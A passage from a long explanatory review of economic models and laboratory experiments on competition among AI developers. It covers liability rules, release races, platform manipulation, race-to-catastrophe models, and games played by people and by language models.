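A milder race is possible when faults are less closely linked. If the technologies in the first example were safe or unsafe independently of each other, a firm would wait if it expected its rival to wait, and release if it expected its rival to release. Choi and colleagues attribute release in this case to fear of missing out. A believable promise to wait may be enough to prevent it, whereas only an enforceable common rule will stop a race in which releasing is better whatever the rival does.

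Shared faults make the race to release worse. If both products are likely to be safe together, a firm that releases early is more likely to face a working rival later, so its head start is worth more. This effect grows stronger as AI systems become more similar. The effect of better testing is less clear, because it makes waiting more attractive both to each firm individually and to the two firms jointly.

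In the first example, firms race only if the early firm keeps at least two thirds of the market. In the market data, followers catch up quickly and customers switch often, which gives some reason to doubt that AI developers have such an advantage. But neither pattern measures the same thing as the model's market share, and the research loop could give a leader an advantage that does not appear in customer data. Firms also act on the advantage they expect, which may be larger than the one they get.

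### Liability as a lever

A court or legislature could correct the single developer's release decision by changing how much the developer pays after an accident. In the model of Choi and colleagues, the right payment is the total harm multiplied by the developer's share of the total benefit. With harm of 100, profit of 10 and consumer surplus of 20, the developer gets a third of the benefit and should pay a third of the harm, about 33. If it had to pay the full 100, it would release only when the risk of an accident was below 9 percent, although release is worthwhile for society at any risk below 23 percent.

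Competition makes it harder to set the right liability. In the race example, both firms would wait if liability were above 27 instead of 20. But with the same external harm and consumer surplus, 20 was the right amount for a single developer, so the higher figure would make firms too cautious when there is no race. Choi and colleagues would rather set liability to align the firms' joint interest with society's and address the race separately, by reducing first-mover advantages and making AI systems less alike. They suggest public support for open-weight models and more computing power for academic researchers, and direct regulation of risky releases where those measures fall short. Supporting open-weight models could backfire if many developers build on the same one and their systems share its faults.

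In an extension of Tsoy's model where an AI provider and its clients bargain over safety spending as well as fees, shifting liability between them without changing the total affects neither safety nor anyone's profit, because the provider passes its share on through higher fees. Increasing total liability raises safety spending if more data would prevent the accidents, but otherwise the extra cost mainly shrinks the market and reduces the incentive to invest. A minimum safety standard never reduces total investment in this model, though a very strict one could lead clients to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market.

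All of this assumes that firms can pay for the harm they cause. A developer worth 50 loses 50 whether an accident causes harm of 50 or 500, so the threat of a larger judgment gives it no added reason to prevent the worse accident. Taxes on risky releases have a different problem. Choi and colleagues cite a model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles in which such a tax fails to produce the best outcome because the regulator cannot observe what developers believe about the risk.

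### Manipulation by a platform that knows more

Manipulation, unlike most accidents, can increase what customers will pay. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers a user one product at a time. A good product is worth 1 and a bad one is worth 0. The user can learn whether a product is good only by using it, and pays a price equal to the probability that it is. Bad products eventually disappoint, but some are "glossy", with an appeal that hides their faults for a while. One of the paper's examples is mobile games that combine impressive graphics with easy early wins.

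Without detailed data, the platform knows no more than the user. It offers the most promising product and moves to the next if that one disappoints. With data on similar people, it can tell which products this user will find glossy, and the user doesn't realize this.

Suppose each product has an even chance of being good, and half of the bad ones are glossy. The platform knows that a glossy product is bad, but the user sees nothing wrong while the gloss lasts. The user grows more confident and becomes willing to pay up to 0.67, instead of 0.50, for a worthless product. A product without gloss has a one in three chance of being bad, in which case the user will discover a fault and stop paying. So the platform prefers to sell the glossy one. If gloss fades quickly, the platform instead steers the user away from products that will soon disappoint, and the data benefits both of them.

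Offering more products can make the manipulation worse. In this example one product in four is glossy, so a platform with two products has at least one glossy product to push 44 percent of the time, and a platform with ten has one 94 percent of the time. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding a product lowers user welfare if gloss lasts long enough, the products look about equally promising, and the platform already offers enough products.

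The model has only one platform, so this result is about adding products to that platform and can't show whether competition between platforms would solve the problem. Acemoglu and colleagues list limits on data collection, more transparency, and the entry of new platforms as possible remedies, provided the new platforms can credibly commit to different policies on data and pricing. But as with the restarting countdown clock, users who don't notice the manipulation have no reason to switch, and an honest newcomer would earn less from each of them. Acemoglu (2021) warned in a broader essay, *Harms of AI*, that promoting competition alone may be insufficient. Measuring how much platforms manipulate people in practice requires field studies.

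### The assumptions behind the results

In Tsoy's model, competition promotes safety because clients pay for accidents. When *b* is zero, as it is for harm to outsiders who neither complain nor sue, clients collect no safety data however hard they compete. In the model of Choi and colleagues, the race to release depends on the first-mover advantage. If tests are perfect and the firms split the later market evenly, neither gains by releasing a product too risky to be worth releasing on its own. The opposite error, too little entry, comes mostly from faults the products share, because a firm learns little from a rival's accident if its own product works differently.

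Spence's result assumes that the seller charges all buyers the same price. A developer could collect what added safety is worth to hospitals by charging them more for a safer version, but this is difficult when the safety comes from training a model that everyone uses. The results of Klein and Leffler and of Shapiro require buyers to notice a fault while the seller still has future sales to lose. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the user doesn't suspect the platform. If the user took any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, the platform could not profit from what it knows.

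The two models of AI development can both be accurate for the same developer. A company may work hard to stop its chatbot from giving bad legal advice, because its clients will pay for that, and still release its next system before it has finished testing for rarer and more serious faults. Neither model includes an accident at one firm that also destroys its rivals, which is the central assumption in models of a race with a shared catastrophe.

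## Models of a race with a shared risk of catastrophe

### Two firms and one prize

Two firms are developing the same powerful technology. The first to succeed wins a prize worth 100, and the other gets nothing. If both work carefully, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 50. Either firm can race by cutting its safety work, which raises its chance to 60 percent if the other stays careful. But each firm that races adds a probability *r* of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing.

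A firm that races alone expects 60(1 − *r*), which beats the 50 it would get by staying careful if *r* is below 1/6. If its rival is already racing, the firm expects 50(1 − *r*)² from racing and 40(1 − *r*) from staying careful, so racing is better if *r* is below 1/5. Each firm therefore races whatever the other does when *r* is below 1/6. The entries are a firm's expected payoff when *r* is 4 percent.

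| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 50 | 38.4 |
| Firm races | 57.6 | 46.1 |

Both firms race, and each expects about 46 instead of 50. If the two merged, the new firm would win the 100 at either speed. Racing would only add risk, so the firm would not race.

If only one firm races, its payoff rises by 7.6 and its rival's falls by 11.6. Most of this comes from the change in each firm's odds of winning, which shifts 10 from the rival to the racer and leaves their combined payoff unchanged. The added risk of catastrophe lowers the racer's payoff by 2.4 and its rival's by 1.6, but the racer ignores the rival's loss. Most economic models of an AI race combine a reward for speed with a danger that each firm only partly takes into account.

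When *r* is between 1/6 and 1/5, each firm races if it expects the other to race and stays careful otherwise. Above 1/5, the danger in this example is large enough that neither firm races, even without an outside rule. Economists disagree about whether that would happen with AI.

### Teams that skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first paper to model such a race for AI. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. If its safety level is *s*, its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for every team. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and disaster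 at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. Halving the enmity would lead two teams to choose complete safety. So would doubling μ, because a team gains less by skimping on safety when capability differences are large.

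The race is more dangerous when teams can see each other's capability. In this two-team example, the risk of catastrophe rises from 50 to 67 percent. The leader has to cut safety far enough to stay ahead of the runner-up, which means cutting nearly all of it when the two are close.

More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3.0 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. With μ at 1 and *e* unchanged, it rises from 56 percent to 72 percent.

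Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to race. If the winner in the two-firm example had to give the loser a quarter of the prize, racing alone would raise a firm's expected payoff only from 50 to 55 before counting the risk, and the firm would race only if *r* were below 1/11. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend the model of Armstrong and colleagues by letting firms pledge to give part of the prize to good causes, rather than to the loser, if they win. They find that firms gain most from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous. The weak point is enforcement, because a firm that has won an enormous prize may also have gained the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

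### The number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Safety delays AGI but makes a catastrophe less likely once it arrives. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger fraction goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

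Their model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of achieving AGI, allowing for the risk, changes from positive to negative for a firm. Firms race even then. Suppose that a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 50, and any firm's AGI has a 70 percent chance of causing one. Achieving AGI first then has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5 for a firm, compared with −35 if a rival gets there first. Each firm would rather that nobody built AGI, but would also rather build it than let a rival do so. Dziuda gives essentially this explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. It could help explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it.

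More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also lower the chance that it ends in catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms can then spend on safety as well as speed, but they raise that chance when the number is above it. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk of catastrophe in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

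A year earlier, Polborn, one of the three, had reached a quite different result. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) finds that competition between two firms is the worst case and that adding more makes every firm less reckless. Each firm in the model decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser limits make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point they trigger a catastrophe for all. In one case where winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, and a small advantage in power is very likely to decide the contest, Polborn's formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two firms, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. The chance falls because taking a little more risk is less likely to put a firm ahead of nine rivals than ahead of one, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the firm however many rivals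 it has.

These are the figures for the safest equilibrium. Dropping every restriction is always an equilibrium too, because a firm that holds back alone doesn't make anyone safer. Adding firms also creates no new sources of accident in this model, since only the loosest limits matter. Polborn holds fixed how eager the most reckless firm is to win, although a larger field is more likely to include an even more reckless firm. That last assumption makes the result a weak reason to welcome more frontier developers. The result does show that whether extra competitors do harm depends on how they change the odds of winning.

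### How fast three developers would race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race among three frontier developers during a "takeoff", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the stakes of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one developer wins a commercial prize, and reaching the end of the takeoff earlier improves a developer's odds of winning.

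Delay helps because safety knowledge builds up and makes every later model less dangerous. If safety research produced no knowledge, a slower pace would only prolong everyone's exposure to danger, and even a rule common to all developers would not slow development.

In the main scenario, the three racing developers each spend half of their computing power on capability research. They get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their total payoff would lower each developer's research share to 0.06 percent, which is close to a halt. This would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the best result would be a 30-month period with a 47 percent probability of catastrophe.

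The key inputs are judgments about a scenario rather than estimates from data. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the 50 percent research share and sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers choose exactly that share. The model therefore takes the speed of the race as given and calculates how much slower development would be under a common rule and which forces account for the difference.

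### The contest and the uncounted hazard

A developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by enough. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added together. Under a common rule, a month's delay costs the developers 0.25 percent, because they discount later profits at that rate, so they accept it whenever it cuts cumulative hazard by more. For a racing developer, the cut must be at least

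*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is now the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three developers, a κ of 7.5 percent and a π of one half, this comes to 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. The first term is three times the discount rate because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and the second term comes from the contest for the prize.

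Gan then removes each force separately.

| Forces at work | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and uncounted hazard (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Uncounted hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the uncounted hazard first lowers the probability to 33 percent, and then removing the contest closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private reason for speed, including the prize, three times as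 much weight relative to the hazard.

Gan also runs the model with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is considered first and 20 percent if it is considered second, averaging 44 percent, so the uncounted hazard explains more of the gap. Below a probability of about 12 percent, the model no longer fits its own assumptions, because discounting and the uncounted hazard would push developers past the 50 percent research share without any contest. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these overall estimates. Anyone who thinks it is no higher cannot use this model to estimate how much the contest matters.

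### More developers, one developer's restraint and full openness

In Gan's main scenario, the race speeds up as the number of developers grows. Two developers spend 11 percent of their computing power on research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. Four or five developers spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the probability rises to 81 percent. Each newcomer brings its own computing power instead of drawing on a fixed pool, so the setup differs from that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The figures also assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers. If every developer adds its own hazard instead, each may race less hard as the number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five developers.

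One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three developers cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since in their model a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down when the prize is large compared with what each developer keeps regardless of who wins, and by speeding up when it is small.

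Full openness would work as well as a common rule. If every developer published each capability finding immediately, nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance all the others, so the developer would bear the full hazard that its work added. Developers would then choose the slow pace by themselves. But actual releases leave out much of the research, and open-weight developers mostly publish finished models. Releases also come late, and a delay of even a few months gives the publisher a head start. Findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out.

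Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement by six AI and chip companies on safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each developer in the model gains as much from racing as before. Audits could still reduce the danger by raising safety effort. If every developer devoted 25 percent of its computing power to safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though they would put the rest into capability research. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent. Gan doesn't model the audits, so these results don't show whether the accord will lead companies to devote more computing power to safety.

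### When rivals can hold a slow pace

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so none can respond to what a rival does later. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time and care only about their own profits. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm's technology stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any moment. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

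Suppose that a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by 30 percent and lowers its rival's by 20 percent, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that the risk is the same at any distance beyond the safe point. There are then three ranges of risk:

- Below 5 percent a year, only racing is stable. If both firms paced themselves, each would give up 0.5 × (30 − 20) = 5 percent of profit growth a year, which is more than the risk costs them.
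- Between 5 and 15 percent, both firms prefer pacing, and it can last because each knows that the other will race if it does. But racing can last too. A leader that slows down alone gives up 0.5 × 30 = 15 percent of growth a year, and its rival soon brings the danger back.
- Above 15 percent, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will, so perpetual racing is no longer stable.

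Self-interest can therefore slow a race, but in this example only at risks that most people would find intolerable. A risk of 4 percent a year is too low to stop the firms from racing, yet it adds up to a 33 percent chance of disaster within ten years. Faster safety progress helps because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the two limits would fall to 2 and 6 percent.

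Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a new model becomes visible, and starts to earn money and create risk, only some time after a firm has built it. A firm can then race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival notices. In the same example, with a discount rate of 15 percent, firms facing a risk of 10 percent a year can sustain pacing if the delay is under about six years. At a risk of 6 percent a year, the delay must be no more than about one year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track unreleased models could shorten this delay.

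*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model by the same two economists, adds distrust by having each firm suspect that its rival may never stop. When both firms would gain by stopping together, low trust leads them to race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end, and with high trust, two rational firms rarely race forever. Detecting a rival's stop more quickly can backfire at moderate trust, because a firm that will soon see its rival stop may prefer to wait and stop second.

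Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it mostly makes restraint easier. Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, so the leader can use information only to judge how close the runner-up is, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. Frontier developers watch each other's releases closely, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better.

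Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, doubts that even an enormous danger would slow a race once it is under way. In the model, the first firm to deploy AGI takes nearly everything. If a rival is about to deploy, holding back changes only who wins, not the danger. A firm suffers the same catastrophe whether it or its rival causes it, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect its decision. Tan differs from Fudenberg and Koh on whether restraint can influence a rival. A firm that slows down reduces the danger if it can influence its rival by doing so, but otherwise just loses the race.

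Tan proposes private liability and prize-sharing as remedies. With two players, liability would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could collect such a sum after an existential disaster, but the threat might still deter a developer that cannot tell beforehand how bad a failure would be.

### What the models assume

In all of these models, being ahead brings a large reward. As with release timing, fast followers and frequent switching may make the actual reward smaller today, though the research loop could increase it. If the contest in Gan's model were half as sensitive to a head start, developers would spend 8 percent of their computing power on research instead of 50 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 percent.

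The models also assume that one firm's accident ruins everyone. Suppose instead that, in the two-firm example, an accident ruined only the firm that caused it and left the prize to the other. A firm with a racing rival would then stay careful once *r* passed about 15 percent, instead of 20, because it could win the prize if its rival had an accident. This incentive for caution is absent when an accident ruins both firms.

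Ruin in these models also covers only the firms' own losses. The common rule in Gan's model is a joint-profit benchmark, so it excludes deaths and losses among everyone else, as well as customers' gains from better AI. The merged firm in the two-firm example stays careful only because it gains nothing from speed. If speed were worth an extra 10, the firm would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 9 percent, however many outsiders were in danger.

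The models differ in what competitors give up for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, safety uses resources that could have gone to speed. Polborn's firms spend nothing on restraint but end up with a weaker product. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety knowledge grows by itself, so the model leaves out the temptation to leave safety research to a rival.

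### If safety also sells

Buyers may pay more for a product from a careful developer, as the clients in Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain do. In the two-firm example with *r* at 4 percent, a fairly modest premium could stop the race. If a careful winner earns at least 20 percent more than the 100 that a racing winner gets, each firm stays careful whatever the other does. If the premium is between about 15 and 20 percent, each stays careful as long as it expects the other to.

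The premium has to depend on the same precautions that prevent the catastrophe. If buyers rewarded only the fixing of everyday errors, a winner that had raced could earn the premium too. If both kinds of winner earned 120 instead of 100, the limits of 1/6 and 1/5 would stay the same, because they depend on the odds and not on the size of the prize.

Revenue from customers during the takeoff period could also slow the race. It would give developers a reason to move computing power from research to paying users, which would delay the most dangerous models. But the revenue could buy more computing power, and some of that would go into research. Gan's model includes neither effect, because its developers earn nothing from customers during takeoff and their computing power follows a fixed growth path.

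## Laboratory experiments on competition and harmful choices

Race models derive behavior from assumed payoffs, and people may not behave as the models predict. Experimenters can check by paying participants to play a simplified race or trade in a small market. They set the payoffs and risks, so they know exactly what participants stand to gain or lose from each choice. But the stakes are only a few pounds, and the participants have never run a company.

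### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to act as rival companies. In each round, paired players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earns more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

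The winner, but not the loser, may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner that chose Unsafe in half the rounds faces a risk of 5, 30 or 45 percent.

The payoffs imply the following average earnings, in points, if each player makes the same choice in every round.

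| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe player against a Safe one | Safe player against an Unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, two players who choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who choose Safe. At 60 or 90 percent, both earn far more if they stay Safe. But even at 90 percent, a player has reason to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice carries a 10 percent risk and otherwise wins the whole prize, for average earnings of about 99. The temptation is weaker if the rival is likely to respond by choosing Unsafe too.

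### What the players did

Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict that player's choices in the race. The data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group.

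The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and not significant after adjusting for players' backgrounds. The lower risk may not explain the difference, because the groups also took part in different months, and 69 percent of the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

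Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted, and the clearest was that players tended to match their rivals. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so in the next round were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. However, the link was less than half as strong, and no longer quite significant, in the statistical model they had registered beforehand, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. It is therefore hard to tell whether players copied the last move or pairs settled early into a careful or reckless pattern.

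The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind was associated with about a one-third increase in the odds of choosing Unsafe. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect is reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. With all situations combined, a player's position made no clear difference.

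The experiment's main limitation for studying market structure is that every player had exactly one rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so their results cannot show whether a third company would make the others more reckless or whether a company without rivals would be careful. The risk was also private, in that a setback cost the winner its earnings but did not affect the other player, whereas in models of a race with a shared catastrophe, one company's accident ruins every company.

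### Language models in the same race

A follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), had seven language models play the same game, each against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models. Humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time.

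GPT-5.4-nano's behavior looks almost human by that measure, but the rival's last move, by far the best predictor of a person's next choice, was close to useless for predicting the model's. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its choices were closer than the human players' to the theoretical benchmark, a model of four simple strategies that predicts 99 percent Unsafe choices at the lowest risk and 2 percent at the highest.

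Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five companies with two of the models. These are the shares of Unsafe choices.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model chooses Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grows. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe much more often here than in two-company races, where it averaged about 55 percent, but competition may not explain the difference because the two sets of races were not matched. Adding companies also lengthens the instructions and changes the payoffs. If everyone chooses Safe, each company gains a third of a point per round in a three-company race but loses a fifth of a point in a five-company race. With only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies, some of the variation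 could also be due to chance.

A larger problem is how easily the instructions change the result. Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, describing the executive as very risk-tolerant instead of very cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. The researchers also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may well do better, but the researchers did not give them the same test.

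Language models' choices in simulated games are weak evidence about how firms behave. A model has no shareholders to satisfy and no staff who might resign, and a sentence in its instructions can affect its choices more than the payoffs do. Such simulations can help researchers find flaws in a game before they pay people to play it. They would be direct evidence about company behavior only if companies let models make release decisions, and then only for the model and instructions in use.

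### Competition and moral behavior

For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked 45 research teams to each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behavior. Each experiment had one group that competed and one that did not. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to the designs, about 400 to each. Because they registered the plans in advance and reported every result, the project avoids the usual bias toward publishing striking findings.

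The teams interpreted the question in different ways. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and received £0.10 for each. Those in the competitive group also received £0.70 if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent, which gave them another reason to lie. In a second design, groups of 25 competed for £10 in a tedious slider task, then each person decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. The first design is closer to a developer that skips tests to release sooner, because the misconduct itself helps to win, while the second measures whether competing makes people less generous in general.

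On average, competition made behavior slightly worse, by about 0.085 standard deviations. The typical person who competed behaved about as well as someone at the 47th percentile of those who didn't. At the 5 percent significance level, behavior was worse under competition in eight designs, better in two, and not clearly different in 35. Dropout rates differed noticeably between the two groups in four designs, and excluding those designs reduces the average effect to about 0.065 standard deviations.

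The differences between designs matter more than the average effect. After removing the variation expected from chance, Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs, twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in roughly three in ten designs. Huber and colleagues calculate that another experiment of this kind could plausibly yield anything from a harm of 0.48 to a benefit of 0.31. A single game, including the AI race, is therefore a poor basis for general conclusions.

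Huber and colleagues found no clear difference in the harm from competition between the 26 designs where bad behavior helped people win and the rest, though they had too few designs to rule one out. They compared competition with no competition, so their results do not show whether having five rivals is worse than having two.

### Paying to spare a third party

Most of those designs measured cheating or generosity, but *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) studied external costs directly. In its laboratory market, sellers could make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or pay more to make a less harmful version. In Switzerland, many buyers and sellers persistently chose the less harmful version, which sold at a higher price. This behavior generally continued when sellers faced more competition.

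That finding qualifies the earlier example of a safety test that costs 10, saves buyers 6 and spares outsiders 30. If buyers would also pay 4 to spare outsiders, they would cover the whole cost. That is only about 13 percent of the harm avoided, so ordinary buyers might be willing to pay it. Outsiders benefit less if only some buyers are willing, because the others can keep buying the harmful version. If half the market switches, half the harm remains. Where a single unsafe product could cause a catastrophe, having some customers choose safer ones does little to protect outsiders.

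The result has held up so far. FORRT's replication database entry, *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, lists one repeat of the experiment and classifies it as successful. In that study, *On the scope of externalities in experimental markets*, Bartling, Valero and Weber (2019) again found substantial concern for third parties, which hardly depended on whether the harm fell on one person or was spread over many. This is encouraging for AI, where many harms are spread thinly. But two of the three researchers had also run the original experiment, so a repeat by an unconnected team would be more convincing.

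In a better-known experiment, Falk and Szech found that fewer participants would give up money to save a mouse's life when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. Bartling, Fehr and Ozdemir (2023) repeated the experiment in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* and found the same difference, but extra comparisons traced it to making the decision repeatedly rather than to the market. Repetition is still a concern for AI safety because developers face the same decision with every release. However, the result suggests that removing rivals would not necessarily make developers behave more ethically.

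Allowing rivals to cooperate may not help much either. In 1999, the European Commission allowed washing machine producers to agree to discontinue their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits. *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2024) describes a laboratory experiment in which sellers could similarly coordinate on product type while still competing on price. Allowing coordination did not significantly change the share of less harmful products sold, and it left buyers with less variety. Because sellers could also coordinate on the harmful product or not coordinate at all, the experiment tested the effect of permission to cooperate, not of a common rule.

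### From participants to companies

The only pooled estimate of competition's effect on people's conduct is small. So if competition makes AI developers much less careful, the main reason is probably the reward for speed, which experimenters set in the laboratory. In the AI race experiment, choosing Unsafe paid more in every round and brought the prize closer. A smaller prize for finishing first might have produced much more caution, and the experiment does not show what size of prize is realistic.

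Companies differ from online participants in ways that could push the result in either direction. A prize of billions is more tempting than £2, but a company can also lose far more from a setback than a participant can. Managers answer to boards and courts, and they can consult safety staff before deciding. But large organizations also divide responsibility, so nobody may feel they made the harmful choice. Most participants in these studies acted alone, against strangers they would never deal with again. Evidence on how firms respond to rivals has to come from actual industries.

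Buyers are probably less willing to pay for the safety of third parties outside the laboratory than in it. Researchers told participants in the market experiments how production could harm a third party. People choosing between chatbots seldom know which developers tested for harm to others, or that such harm is possible.

Markets also select among companies, which an average effect on individuals does not capture. Pham and colleagues report that winners of the two-player race had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Part of this gap is built into the game, because choosing Unsafe moves a player forward faster. But wherever cutting safety also saves companies time, the leading companies will tend to be less careful, even if competition has not changed how any of them behaves.

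## Natural experiments in other industries

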